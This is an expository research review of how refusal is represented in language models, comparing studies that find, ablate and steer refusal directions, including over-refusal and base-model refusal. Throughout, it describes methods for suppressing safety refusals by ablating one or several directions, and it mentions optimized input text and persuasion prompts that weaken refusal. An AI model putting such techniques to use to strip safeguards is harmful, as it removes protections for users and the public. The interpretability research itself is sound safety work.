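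It is less obvious that ablating a basis vector could suppress refusal while leaving 80% of the signal. Wollschläger and colleagues ablate at every layer, but repetition alone does not remove a larger share. Ablating the same direction twice in a row removes nothing the second time, and if each layer adds a fixed amount along t, ablation removes a fifth of each contribution, leaving 80% of the sum.

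The sum shrinks further if later layers read the weakened signal and write new copies in proportion to it, which can happen when attention carries information from one token to another. Ablation removes another fifth from a copy of the 80% signal, leaving 64%. After three successive copies, 41% remains, and after nine, 11%. Whether the model still refuses then depends on how many times it copies the signal and how strong the signal must be to trigger refusal.

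The effect of ablating a basis vector also depends on the harmless baseline. In the earlier example from the discussion of affine edits, harmless prompts averaged 5 along the refusal direction and harmful ones 8. If these offsets lie entirely along t, ablating a basis vector lowers the harmful average to 6.4, which is more than halfway to the original harmless average even though 80% of the component remains.

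Overlap with one direction, t, could therefore explain much of the cone. It less easily explains the result in Gemma 2 2B that different directions work best on different prompts. If only overlap with t mattered, the direction closest to t should do at least as well as the others on every prompt, apart from chance differences in the replies.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Later layers can connect two perpendicular directions. For example, if an activation is (2, 1) and a layer adds twice the second entry to the first, the result is (4, 1). Ablating the second axis before that layer gives (2, 0), which the layer leaves unchanged, so the first entry ends up at 2 instead of 4.

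Wollschläger and colleagues found such interactions in real models. They trained a refusal direction to be exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction reduced the presence of the other in later layers. The trained direction might therefore be an earlier stage of the same mechanism.

To exclude such cases, they required representational independence. In symbols, two directions λ and μ meet this condition over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

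cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after ablating μ, λ)

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after ablating λ, μ)

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation at layer l. The ablation acts at every layer up to and including l, so the definition covers indirect effects through earlier layers as well as direct overlap.

They enforced this approximately by adding a loss term that penalizes differences between the two sides of each equation. The penalty covers only the first 90% of the layers, because applying it closer to the end restricts the output too much. Some interaction near the end is hard to avoid, since both directions influence whether the model refuses or answers.

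They then searched for directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference in means and of all earlier directions. Several of these suppressed refusal significantly more than random directions did. Later directions had weaker effects, either because each added constraint makes the optimization harder or because the models have only a few such directions.

In Gemma 2 2B, adding each independent direction to the ablation suppressed more refusals, though the gains became smaller. Ablating four or more together had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. By contrast, ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

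A single underlying direction would also produce the combined effect, so the effect supports this conclusion less than it seems to. In the five-dimensional example, ablating one basis vector leaves 80% of the signal along t, while ablating four together leaves only 20%.

Independence is harder to explain with a single direction. If t overlapped with both the difference in means and a new direction, and later layers copied the signal along t, then ablating the new direction would also weaken what those layers write along the difference in means. The penalty discourages this effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference in means and the first independent direction barely affected each other's presence, so they seem to reach the late layers by mostly separate routes. The last layers may still combine them into a single refusal signal, so a model could have several independent refusal directions even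 if one direction is enough to read off its final decision.

### Whether the model normally uses these directions

Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they generated using the difference-in-means direction. They ablated that direction to produce the harmful answers and added it to produce the refusals. Training therefore favored new directions that reproduced the effects of the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

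Gradient descent may also find directions that work through pathways the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way this can happen. Suppose that the first entry of an activation varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, while the second would affect the output but normally stays near zero. If the activation's component along a direction that mixes the two is replaced with its value from another input, the difference between the inputs in the first entry also changes the second, which then changes the output.

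Ablation can do the same. Ablating the direction halfway between the two axes turns (2, 0) into (1, −1). The model would not normally produce the −1 in the second entry, and this value can change the output. A successful ablation therefore does not prove that the model was using the ablated direction.

Training can favour such exaggerated effects. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared copying the whole activation from one input to another with copying only its component along a trained direction. They trained the direction with cross-entropy, a common loss that keeps rewarding larger effects on the output. In a film-review task with a small Qwen model, copying the final activation's component along one trained direction changed the output three times as much as copying the whole activation. This is possible because the rest of the activation pushes the output the other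 way. When they changed the loss to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied tasks such as grammar, sentiment and factual recall, and they copied activations instead of ablating directions, so their numbers do not apply to refusal. But Wollschläger and colleagues also train with cross-entropy, so a trained direction's large effect does not reliably show how much the model normally relies on it.

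A more general objection is that different steering vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding a component that later layers ignore does not change a steering vector's effect, at least for small changes. For example, suppose later layers ignore a vector n that is perpendicular to a steering vector t and equally long. Steering with t + n or t − n then has the same effect as steering with t, yet t + n and t − n are perpendicular to each other. A single effective direction is therefore enough to produce a two-dimensional cone, and wider models may have more ignored directions, which would allow higher-dimensional cones.

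Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods on five traits, including formality and politeness, in models with three and eight billion parameters. The two methods' vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects differed little. The effects could also be similar because neither vector did much, so the algebra is more convincing than this experiment.

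Refusal also appears to be redundant in the weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods of selecting the most important 1% of weights for installing refusal in a model. Both methods successfully installed refusal, though their selections overlapped by 3 to 6% in four models. The paper connects this result to the independent directions in activation space, but many different sets of weights could also write to the same direction.

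Wollschläger and colleagues showed that input text alone can change a model's activations along one of their independent directions. They found text that, when added to harmful prompts, reduced the direction's presence in the activations and made the model refuse less often. However, they had optimized the text partly to cause this reduction, so the test does not show that activations vary along the direction for ordinary prompts. Comparing ordinary harmful and harmless requests along each independent direction would be more informative.

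### A dominant direction and several smaller ones

One can also look at what safety training changes inside a model, instead of training directions towards chosen replies. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests disguised as, for example, fiction or role-play. At each layer, they fitted a linear map plus a constant from the activations before training to those after it. They then broke the change down into perpendicular directions, ordered by size.

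Their dimension count is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of this change, so it measures variation. When they trained the model on example replies, the count was one in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. When they trained it on preferences between pairs of replies, the count kept rising through the last layer.

The largest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, and removing it at layer 25 left the trained model unable to refuse. In the middle layers, the largest direction was most active on harmful subject matter, while smaller directions tracked how a request was phrased. One of these was active on words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and made refusal less likely. Another was active on mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, and strengthened the refusal signal in later layers.

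A third small direction was active when a prompt combined an imaginary scenario with a cheerful opening line for the model to repeat. With this direction removed, the model stopped refusing prompts of this kind but still refused other disguised requests. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on several features of the request that feed into one dominant direction. This is compatible with there being both a single direction that strongly controls refusal and smaller ones that matter only for particular prompts.

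These counts describe what training added, so they can miss features the model already had, such as the ability to recognize toxic content. Pan and colleagues expect larger models and more varied training data to produce more directions.

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, also found one main direction and weaker additional ones, in four Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and in Qwen 2.5 7B. The method takes seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for the cone search, because it doesn't need to run the language model at every training step. It trains a nonlinear classifier f on stored activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then computes

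M = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the activations x

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest. The leading eigenvectors of M are therefore the directions to which the score is most sensitive overall. The method uses M to retrain the classifier and repeats this a few times. This finds directions useful for detecting harmful requests, and Winninger then tested whether they also control refusal.

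Ablating one direction was enough to suppress most refusals in the smaller Qwen 3 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Winninger had to ablate at least three directions before the model answered more than half of the harmful requests, and in the 14-billion-parameter model five were not enough. Ablating up to ten random directions had no effect in either model. The first direction mattered most, and ablating the others without it was much less effective.

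Winninger removed the weaker directions only partially, in proportion to their eigenvalues, so removing them completely might have given a different count. The scoring is also uncertain, since the two AI judges agreed on only 84% of the replies. The trend with size comes from only four models in one family.

Adding the directions to activations on harmless requests gave different results. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the first direction induced refusal, while the second did so on some requests but soon made the model produce nonsense. The third to fifth had almost no effect. Counting only the directions that both induce and suppress refusal would therefore give a lower number than counting by ablation alone. In the Qwen 2.5 cones, by contrast, most directions could induce refusal but fewer could suppress it. The two methods may be finding different subspaces, and Winninger leaves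 open how they are related.

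## Refusals given for different reasons

Almost all the refusals in the experiments so far were responses to harmful requests. Models also refuse because they lack an ability, such as listening to a recording, or because a request leaves out information they need. Some refusals are mistakes, and some happen only because the prompt tells the model to refuse. If these refusals work differently inside the model, a direction found with harmful requests describes only part of refusal.

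### Eleven categories of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal in three chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things a model cannot do or be, and two concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last is labelled "over-refusal", but its refusal examples come from the unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, so in practice it is another safety category.

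Each direction came from 32 prompts that should be refused and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though pairs ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. New samples from the same category gave directions with average cosines of at least 0.97, so the differences between categories are not sampling noise. A clustering algorithm separated the seven safety and policy directions from the four that concern missing ability or information.

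The choice of prompts also affects these figures. Ten of the categories share one pool of harmless prompts, so anything peculiar to that pool enters all ten directions and makes them look more alike. The prompts to be refused came from four datasets, and the choice of dataset seems to affect the directions too. CoCoNot supplied all four ability and information categories as well as a safety category. Its safety direction has an average cosine of 0.64 with the four ability and information directions, while the safety direction from another dataset, WildGuardMix, averages 0.24 with them.

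### Steering changes the wording more than the decision

Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction. Their 200 test prompts were half harmful and half harmless, and without steering each model refused half of each kind. Strong steering along almost any direction made the models refuse nearly everything. In Gemma, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% on both kinds of prompt. The clearest exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect.

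They conclude that all the directions act as a single control that raises refusal and over-refusal together. However, the test could hardly have found differences at full strength, where the directions make the model refuse everything. At 60% of that strength in Gemma, all the directions raised refusal of harmful prompts to at least 94%, but their effects on harmless prompts differed. The safety and policy directions made the model refuse 96 to 100% of harmless prompts, compared with 47 to 71% for the other four.

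The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. When the prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for unsupported requests produced the reply that the model was a text-based AI without a body. The direction for incomplete requests produced a reply that the model did not understand, and the one for professional advice added a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer. Joad and colleagues used another model to classify 25 refusals per direction by the reason given. In Gemma, every refusal produced by steering along either of the two ability directions cited the model's limitations. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals.

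The wording might only reflect the topics of the prompts used to find each direction. To test this, the researchers rewrote the prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the same topic. In one case, they rewrote safety prompts as requests for things the model cannot do, and the resulting direction raised the number of refusals citing a limitation from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites had little or no effect, with gains of at most seven. The reason for refusing can therefore affect a direction independently of the topic, but only one rewrite showed this clearly.

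### A shared core of latents

Directions at such different angles could have similar effects if they were built largely from the same parts. Joad and colleagues looked for these parts in Gemma and Llama using sparse autoencoders. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often they activated on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten latents increased both refusal and over-refusal, much as the original directions had. Top-ranked latents also reconstructed the original directions well, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

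They describe a core of latents shared by all categories and a tail of latents that each appear in only one or a few. One tail latent responds to requests for harassing messages, and another responds to requests to transcribe audio. Some latents are hard to assign to a single reason. For example, one responded to requests with missing attachments in one set of prompts and to requests for malware in another.

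The shared core is probably smaller than reported. Joad and colleagues compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each category and counted about 880 shared by all 11 categories at each of three layers in Gemma. But their table of overlaps shows that some pairs of categories share only 731 to 787 latents, depending on the layer, so all 11 cannot share more than that. Such long lists may also overstate the overlap, because a sparse autoencoder activates only a small part of its dictionary on any one token, and the lower ranks may therefore contain latents that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

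### Why ablating one category's direction can fail

In the ablation test, Joad and colleagues pooled prompts the model normally refused from all 11 categories and counted how many refusals disappeared after ablating each direction. Most single-category directions had little effect, and the best one stopped 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama. Directions from broader sets of prompts stopped far more, with main results of 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma.

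The earlier example with two types of refusal shows how this can happen. Type A refusals sit at (2, 1), type B refusals at (2, −1) and harmless prompts at (0, 0), so the first entry is what the two types share. The cosine between their directions is 0.6. Ablating type A's direction from a type B refusal gives

(2, −1) − 0.6 × (2, 1) = (0.8, −1.6)

The shared entry has fallen from 2 to 0.8, so 40% of it remains.

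| Direction ablated | Type A becomes | Type B becomes | Shared component left in type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's | (0, 0) | (0.8, −1.6) | 40% |
| Pooled | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0% |

If the model refuses whenever the first entry exceeds ½, ablating type A's direction stops type A refusals but not type B refusals, while ablating the pooled direction stops both. More generally, if the two types' vectors have equal length and a cosine of c, ablating type A's direction subtracts c times type A's vector from type B's. Both vectors have the same shared component, so a fraction 1 − c of it remains in type B's. At the typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, between 40% and 60% would remain.

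Steering is less sensitive to the choice of direction. Adding a vector along type A's direction moves an activation along the shared axis 89% as far as adding an equally long vector along the pooled direction. This could explain why, in the tests, almost any category's direction induced refusal but few suppressed it across categories.

The example cannot explain all the failures. In it, ablating a category's own direction stops that category's refusals, but in Gemma, ablating the direction for professional advice stopped no refusals in a test set drawn from all the categories. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92, so ablating one should leave only 8% of the shared component in the other. In fact, ablating the hate speech direction stopped under 1% of refusals across all the safety and policy categories. Adding that direction made Gemma refuse everything,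 so it can affect refusal. One possible cause is the baseline problem that Marshall and colleagues raised. Ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, which may be far from its usual level on harmless prompts.

### Which mixture worked

The main table attributes the headline results for Qwen, Llama and Gemma to a direction built by drawing equally from all 11 categories. But according to the appendix, the Qwen figure came from a curated set of WildGuardMix prompts, and the Llama and Gemma figures came from the best of five draws of short questions that the model had clearly refused. This table gives the share of refusals that each method stopped.

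| Refused prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix prompts, as one of the 11 categories | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| WildGuardMix prompts, curated set | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Three prompts from each category, average of five draws | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Short, clearly refused questions from all categories, average of five draws | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
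| Short, clearly refused questions from all categories, best of five draws | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Mixing categories is therefore neither necessary nor enough to find a direction that stops most refusals. The direction from the curated set does so even though its prompts come from a single safety dataset, whereas the direction from an even mixture of categories stops fewer than half on average. In Qwen, the direction from XSTest alone also transferred well, stopping 74% of refusals in the main table and 92% in the appendix. Selecting clear refusals seems to help, perhaps because they bring the direction closer to what the categories share, but Joad and colleagues do not isolate the cause.

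The appendix also helps resolve an apparent contradiction. In the main text, ablating a "safety-derived direction" suppresses safety refusals. In Gemma, refusal fell to 0–15% in the safety and policy categories and to 34–45% in the other four. Yet ablating the WildGuardMix category direction in the first row, which is also a safety direction, stopped almost no refusals of any kind in Gemma. The paper does not specify how its authors built the direction for the main-text test, but the results resemble those of the curated set. If they used that set, the two findings concern different safety directions and are compatible.

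Even the most effective direction in each model stopped a larger share of refusals in the safety and policy categories than in the ability and information categories: 97% versus 41% in Gemma, 79% versus 52% in Llama, and 92% versus 76% in Qwen. Refusals for different reasons thus share a component that one direction can largely remove, but those about ability and information seem to depend on something else as well, especially in Gemma.

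### Comparing reasons with matched prompts

Datasets for different kinds of refusal also differ in topic and style, which makes their directions hard to compare. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced this problem by writing prompts in groups of four. One prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model cannot know, and another for a real person's, which would invade that person's privacy. Each of these two prompts had a control that the model could properly answer. They kept only the 213 groups in which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls. Three were ordinary chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were versions given extra refusal training.

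The directions for the two reasons had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. These are higher than most of the comparable figures from Joad and colleagues, which suggests that differences between datasets had made the reasons look more distinct than they are. By the formula above, ablating one direction would leave 21 to 30% of the shared component in the other type of refusal. Son and colleagues tested steering but not ablation, so this is a prediction.

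They also found that a linear probe trained to recognise safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. They take this to mean that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Another explanation is that the probe's threshold does not transfer. If missing knowledge shifts activations further than safety concerns do, a threshold set for the larger shift will miss many of the smaller ones, even when both lie along the same direction. Measuring transfer by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, would help distinguish the two explanations.

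Son and colleagues propose that a model first selects a refusal and then the reason for it. In the last layers, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words about law and privacy from words about what information is available. This fits the finding that steering along different directions changes the stated reason.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also used matched prompts but found much less overlap. They studied three reasons not to answer (an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request) in Qwen3-4B. The prompts in each pair shared a template and differed only in the part that gave the reason. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosines between the directions for the three reasons were 0.09 to 0.19.

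Nevertheless, steering with either the missing-knowledge direction or the harm direction affected all three kinds of response. For example, steering away from the harm direction made the model invent an actress when asked about a fictional film role. The ambiguity direction affected responses to missing knowledge but not to harmful requests.

For their contrast sets, Son and colleagues kept only prompts that the models refused, while Itai and colleagues labelled prompts by whether the model *should* abstain. Without steering, Itai and colleagues' model confidently answered some of the ambiguous questions, so their ambiguity direction may partly represent ambiguity itself, which need not resemble refusal. The studies also differ in the models and layers compared, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026),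 Aaliyan compared the effects of ablating the abstention and safety refusal directions and found that the two behaviours do not share one dominant direction.

### Refusing because of an instruction

A model may also refuse a harmless question because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared this with safety refusal in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They introduced steering dimensionality, which is t for a behaviour if adding directions up to t improves steering at both inducing and suppressing it, while adding more than t makes little further difference.

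The researchers tested sets of one, two, three and five directions, and used three methods to derive them from the differences between 200 pairs of activations. K-means groups the differences and takes the average of each group as a direction. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the differences are largest overall. Principal component analysis does the same after subtracting the mean difference. They counted an intervention as successful only if the reply remained coherent. They steered at one layer and ablated across the middle third of the layers.

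One direction was enough for safety refusal in both models, and more directions added little. K-means and SVD worked in both models, but principal component analysis (PCA) worked only in Qwen. PCA may have done worse because it subtracts the mean. In the two-type example, only the second axis varies after the mean is subtracted, so the first principal component misses the shared direction entirely. It can still find that direction if the strength of the shared component varies enough between prompts.

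Refusal on instruction was much harder to control. In Llama, ablating up to five directions did not suppress it. In the Qwen model, ablation changed the replies but made many of them incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry than five dimensions can capture.

However, they built the two contrast sets differently. For safety refusal, they compared harmful and harmless *prompts*, using the activation before the model began to reply. For general refusal, they compared refusing and helpful *responses* to the same harmless questions, using the activation at the end of each response. That later activation may mostly represent what the response says and how it ends, and may contain little of the signal that causes a model to refuse.

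Their own tests support this explanation. The five response-based directions also failed to suppress Llama's refusals of ordinary harmful requests, although a single direction computed from prompts does suppress them. The set may also lack the right direction for instructed refusal, so its failure there does not show that instructed refusal needs more than five directions. A fairer test would compare the model's activations just before it replies to the same question with and without the instruction to refuse.

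Wang and colleagues have better evidence that safety refusals and instructed refusals differ. Ablating the safety direction stopped safety refusals but had little effect on instructed ones. Instructed refusal may simply be instruction following. This would fit the earlier observation by Arditi and colleagues that a model with its refusal direction ablated could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked.

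### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Even when a request is harmful, refusing it involves both recognising the harm and declining to help, which most contrast sets cannot separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by including harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by harmfulness, while those at the last of the fixed tokens that end the prompt grouped by whether the model would refuse.

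| | Closest group at the end of the request | Closest group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the model accepts | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless requests the model refuses | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. They report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2, though some of the difference may be due to token position. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not show that the two have different roles.

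To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They infer that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction triggers a refusal without changing that judgement.

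The second half of this inference is weaker, because a direction that only encourages negative replies would also leave the answer at "No". In an example with a bomb-making request, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". A reader objected in the comments on the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting tokens that express refusal. The experiment still shows that the two directions have different effects, because they push the model toward opposite answers on harmless requests.

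This separation may explain how refusal could look both simple and complex. The harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did, as one would expect if several judgements fed into a more uniform decision. With some prompts designed to get around refusal, the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal remained strong. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of the prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

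### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal helps test whether a refusal direction depends on actual harm. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied harmless tasks applied to alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations grouped mainly by task, and over-refused prompts stayed close to answered prompts for the same task instead of forming a separate group.

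Throughout the middle layers, it took more principal components to account for 80% of the variation among over-refusals than among refusals of harmful requests. This count measures variation, so it could be high because the prompts differ in ways unrelated to the decision to refuse. The main comparison also had only 48 over-refusals, all from sentiment analysis and translation.

Ablation tests more directly what controls refusal. Removing the direction for refusal of harmful requests reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25% and refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. An intervention adjusted to each task eliminated over-refusal and left refusal of harmful requests at 30%. The two kinds of refusal are therefore controlled partly by the same thing, but information about the task helps target over-refusal. Each task might need only one direction, so these results don't show that over-refusal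 needs several.

Maskey and colleagues also compared the over-refusal directions of different tasks and measured how much of that set the best single direction could capture. They repeated this for harmful refusal and in two other models.

| Model | Share of over-refusal directions captured | Share of harmful-refusal directions captured |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
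| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The large gap in Llama almost disappears in the other two models. Sampling noise could explain some of the remaining gap, because over-refusals were rare for several tasks, and directions averaged over only a few prompts are noisier, which makes them look less alike.

Estimates of how closely over-refusal resembles harmful refusal vary just as widely. In the larger dataset they used to compare models, Maskey and colleagues found a cosine between the two directions of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma 3. In a similar comparison in Gemma 2, using harmless prompts that the model had actually refused, Joad and colleagues found an average of only about 0.10. These studies used different models, prompts and positions in the network, so they do not establish a general angle between the two directions. Among the models Maskey and colleagues tested, over-refusal is clearly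 more varied than harmful refusal only in Llama.

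## How training shapes the number of refusal dimensions

Refusals in different languages, on different topics and for different reasons often share a component that lies along one direction and can be removed. Labunets suggests that the training data partly explains this. Developers commonly train models to refuse by using harmful requests paired with written refusals, many of which begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". If this repetition concentrates refusal on one direction, more varied openings should spread it over several.

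### From repeated openings to one direction

To choose its next token, a model compares its final-layer activation with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the token. Refusal training uses the loss −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability that the model gives to the refusal's first token, r. This loss falls fastest if the activation moves along

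w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Here w_r is the output vector of the target token, and the bracketed term is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training therefore pushes the activation towards the target token's vector and away from the vectors of tokens the model currently gives high probability. If every refusal starts with "I", the first term is the same whatever the request was about.

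Labunets measures the variety of openings by stable rank, the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the squared length along their strongest direction. Represent each refusal by a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 for the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. With N refusals, the total squared length is N. Vectors for different tokens are perpendicular, so the strongest direction is that of the commonest opening, and the squared length along it is the number of refusals that start that way. This gives the lemma:

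stable rank = 1 / (share of the commonest opening)

| Openings of 80 refusals | Share of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 100% | 1 |
| 48 alike, 32 different from these | 60% | 1.67 |
| 16 openings, five refusals each | 6.25% | 16 |

In the second case, the stable rank is the same whether the other 32 refusals share one opening or have 32 different ones. Adding a few rare alternatives to a dataset dominated by "I'm sorry" would therefore barely change the stable rank.

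### Why activations vary less than the openings

A stable rank of 16 in the targets produces a much lower stable rank in the activations. One reason is the second term of the push, which subtracts the model's prediction from the target. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 1 as its first token, and the training targets are 16 other openings, all equally common. Every example then pushes the model away from "I" as well as towards that example's opening. Each resulting vector has a 1 at the target token and a −1 at "I", so any two vectors with different openings have a cosine of 0.5. For m equally common openings, the stable rank of these vectors is 2m/(m + 1), which is 1.88 for 16 openings and stays below 2 for any m. In Labunets's measurements, the stable rank of the final-layer push likewise rose with the number of openings but soon levelled off.

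The output vectors of different openings may also overlap, which would reduce the spread further. Training changes activations only through the model's weights, which limits how far and in which directions the activations can move. Harmful prompts also have more in common than how their refusals begin, including the core of latents shared by refusals for different reasons. Finally, a model may not reproduce the variety in a dataset. On one set of prompts, the dataset's refusals had much more varied openings than the model's own.

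### Tests on OLMo 2

Labunets tested five versions of OLMo 2 1B, which the Allen Institute for AI released from several stages of training, on 60 harmful prompts. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, rarely refused, and ablating the difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, the model refused nearly every prompt, and ablation reduced refusal. Ablation reduced refusal considerably more after the later stages, although the direction changed little. The stages differ in data, length and method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

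Labunets then tested whether the push from the first token points along the refusal direction. Starting each time from the finished model, Labunets took one tiny training step on a single prompt and recorded how the activations moved. On average, steps towards a refusal moved them along the refusal direction, while steps towards a compliant reply or random English words moved them the opposite way. Both these movements and the refusal activations, measured from the harmless mean, had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, although 60 prompts would have allowed up to 60.

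The match was only partial beyond the average direction. At layer 7, where ablation was effective, the strongest axis of the movements had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The remaining directions overlapped with those of the refusal activations about as much for random words as for refusals. The overlap was consistently greater for refusals only at the last layer. Testing a model that has already learned to refuse is also a problem, because any step that makes a refusal more likely would probably move activations along a direction that controls refusal, however that direction first arose.

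Varying the openings of refusals during training is a better test. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the finished model on each version. To compare copies with similar refusal rates, Labunets used each copy's first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the time. More openings gave the refusal activations a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and made ablating a single direction less effective.

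The copies took different numbers of steps to reach 60%, and the effect of ablation rose and fell quickly during training. But two of the copies still differed when ablation had its largest effect on each, lowering the refusal rate by 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by 37.5 with 16.

This is good evidence that openings affect how much of refusal lies along one direction, at least in this small model. But Labunets never ablated more than one direction at a time, so the results don't establish how many control refusal after varied training. Ablating two or three might have removed the varied refusals completely. Labunets also tested each direction on the same prompts used to compute it, so it may not work on new ones. Openings are unlikely to be the only factor, since Winninger had to ablate more directions in larger Qwen 3 models, even though models from one family have probably learned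 from similar refusals.

### Refusal before safety training

If base models already refuse, refusal training cannot be the only source of the refusal direction. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, these models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for their chat versions. In Qwen and Gemma, adding a refusal direction from the chat model made the base model refuse more, and ablating it almost eliminated the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models.

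LLaMA 1 gave a different result. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but ablation did not stop these refusals. They were short and blunt, and steering the model with its own direction often made it claim that it did not understand the request or could not do it. Its developers collected the training data before ChatGPT's release, whereas the other two models came later and may have learned from ChatGPT's refusals. Readers of the post added that the training data for Qwen 2, the next generation, included text written by earlier Qwen models.

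Chatbot refusals in pre-training data could reconcile the findings with Labunets's mechanism. Pre-training also rewards a model for predicting the next token, so many refusals that begin alike would push activations in the same way during pre-training. LLaMA 1 had no working direction, which fits this account, but one model is weak support, and LLaMA 1 was also less capable than the newer models. Ablation could also have failed because zero was the wrong baseline.

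The result for the OLMo base model may depend on how Labunets prompted it. According to a comment on the post by Kissane and colleagues, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain question-and-answer format, but all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. Labunets acknowledges that the method may have missed refusal mechanisms in the OLMo base model.

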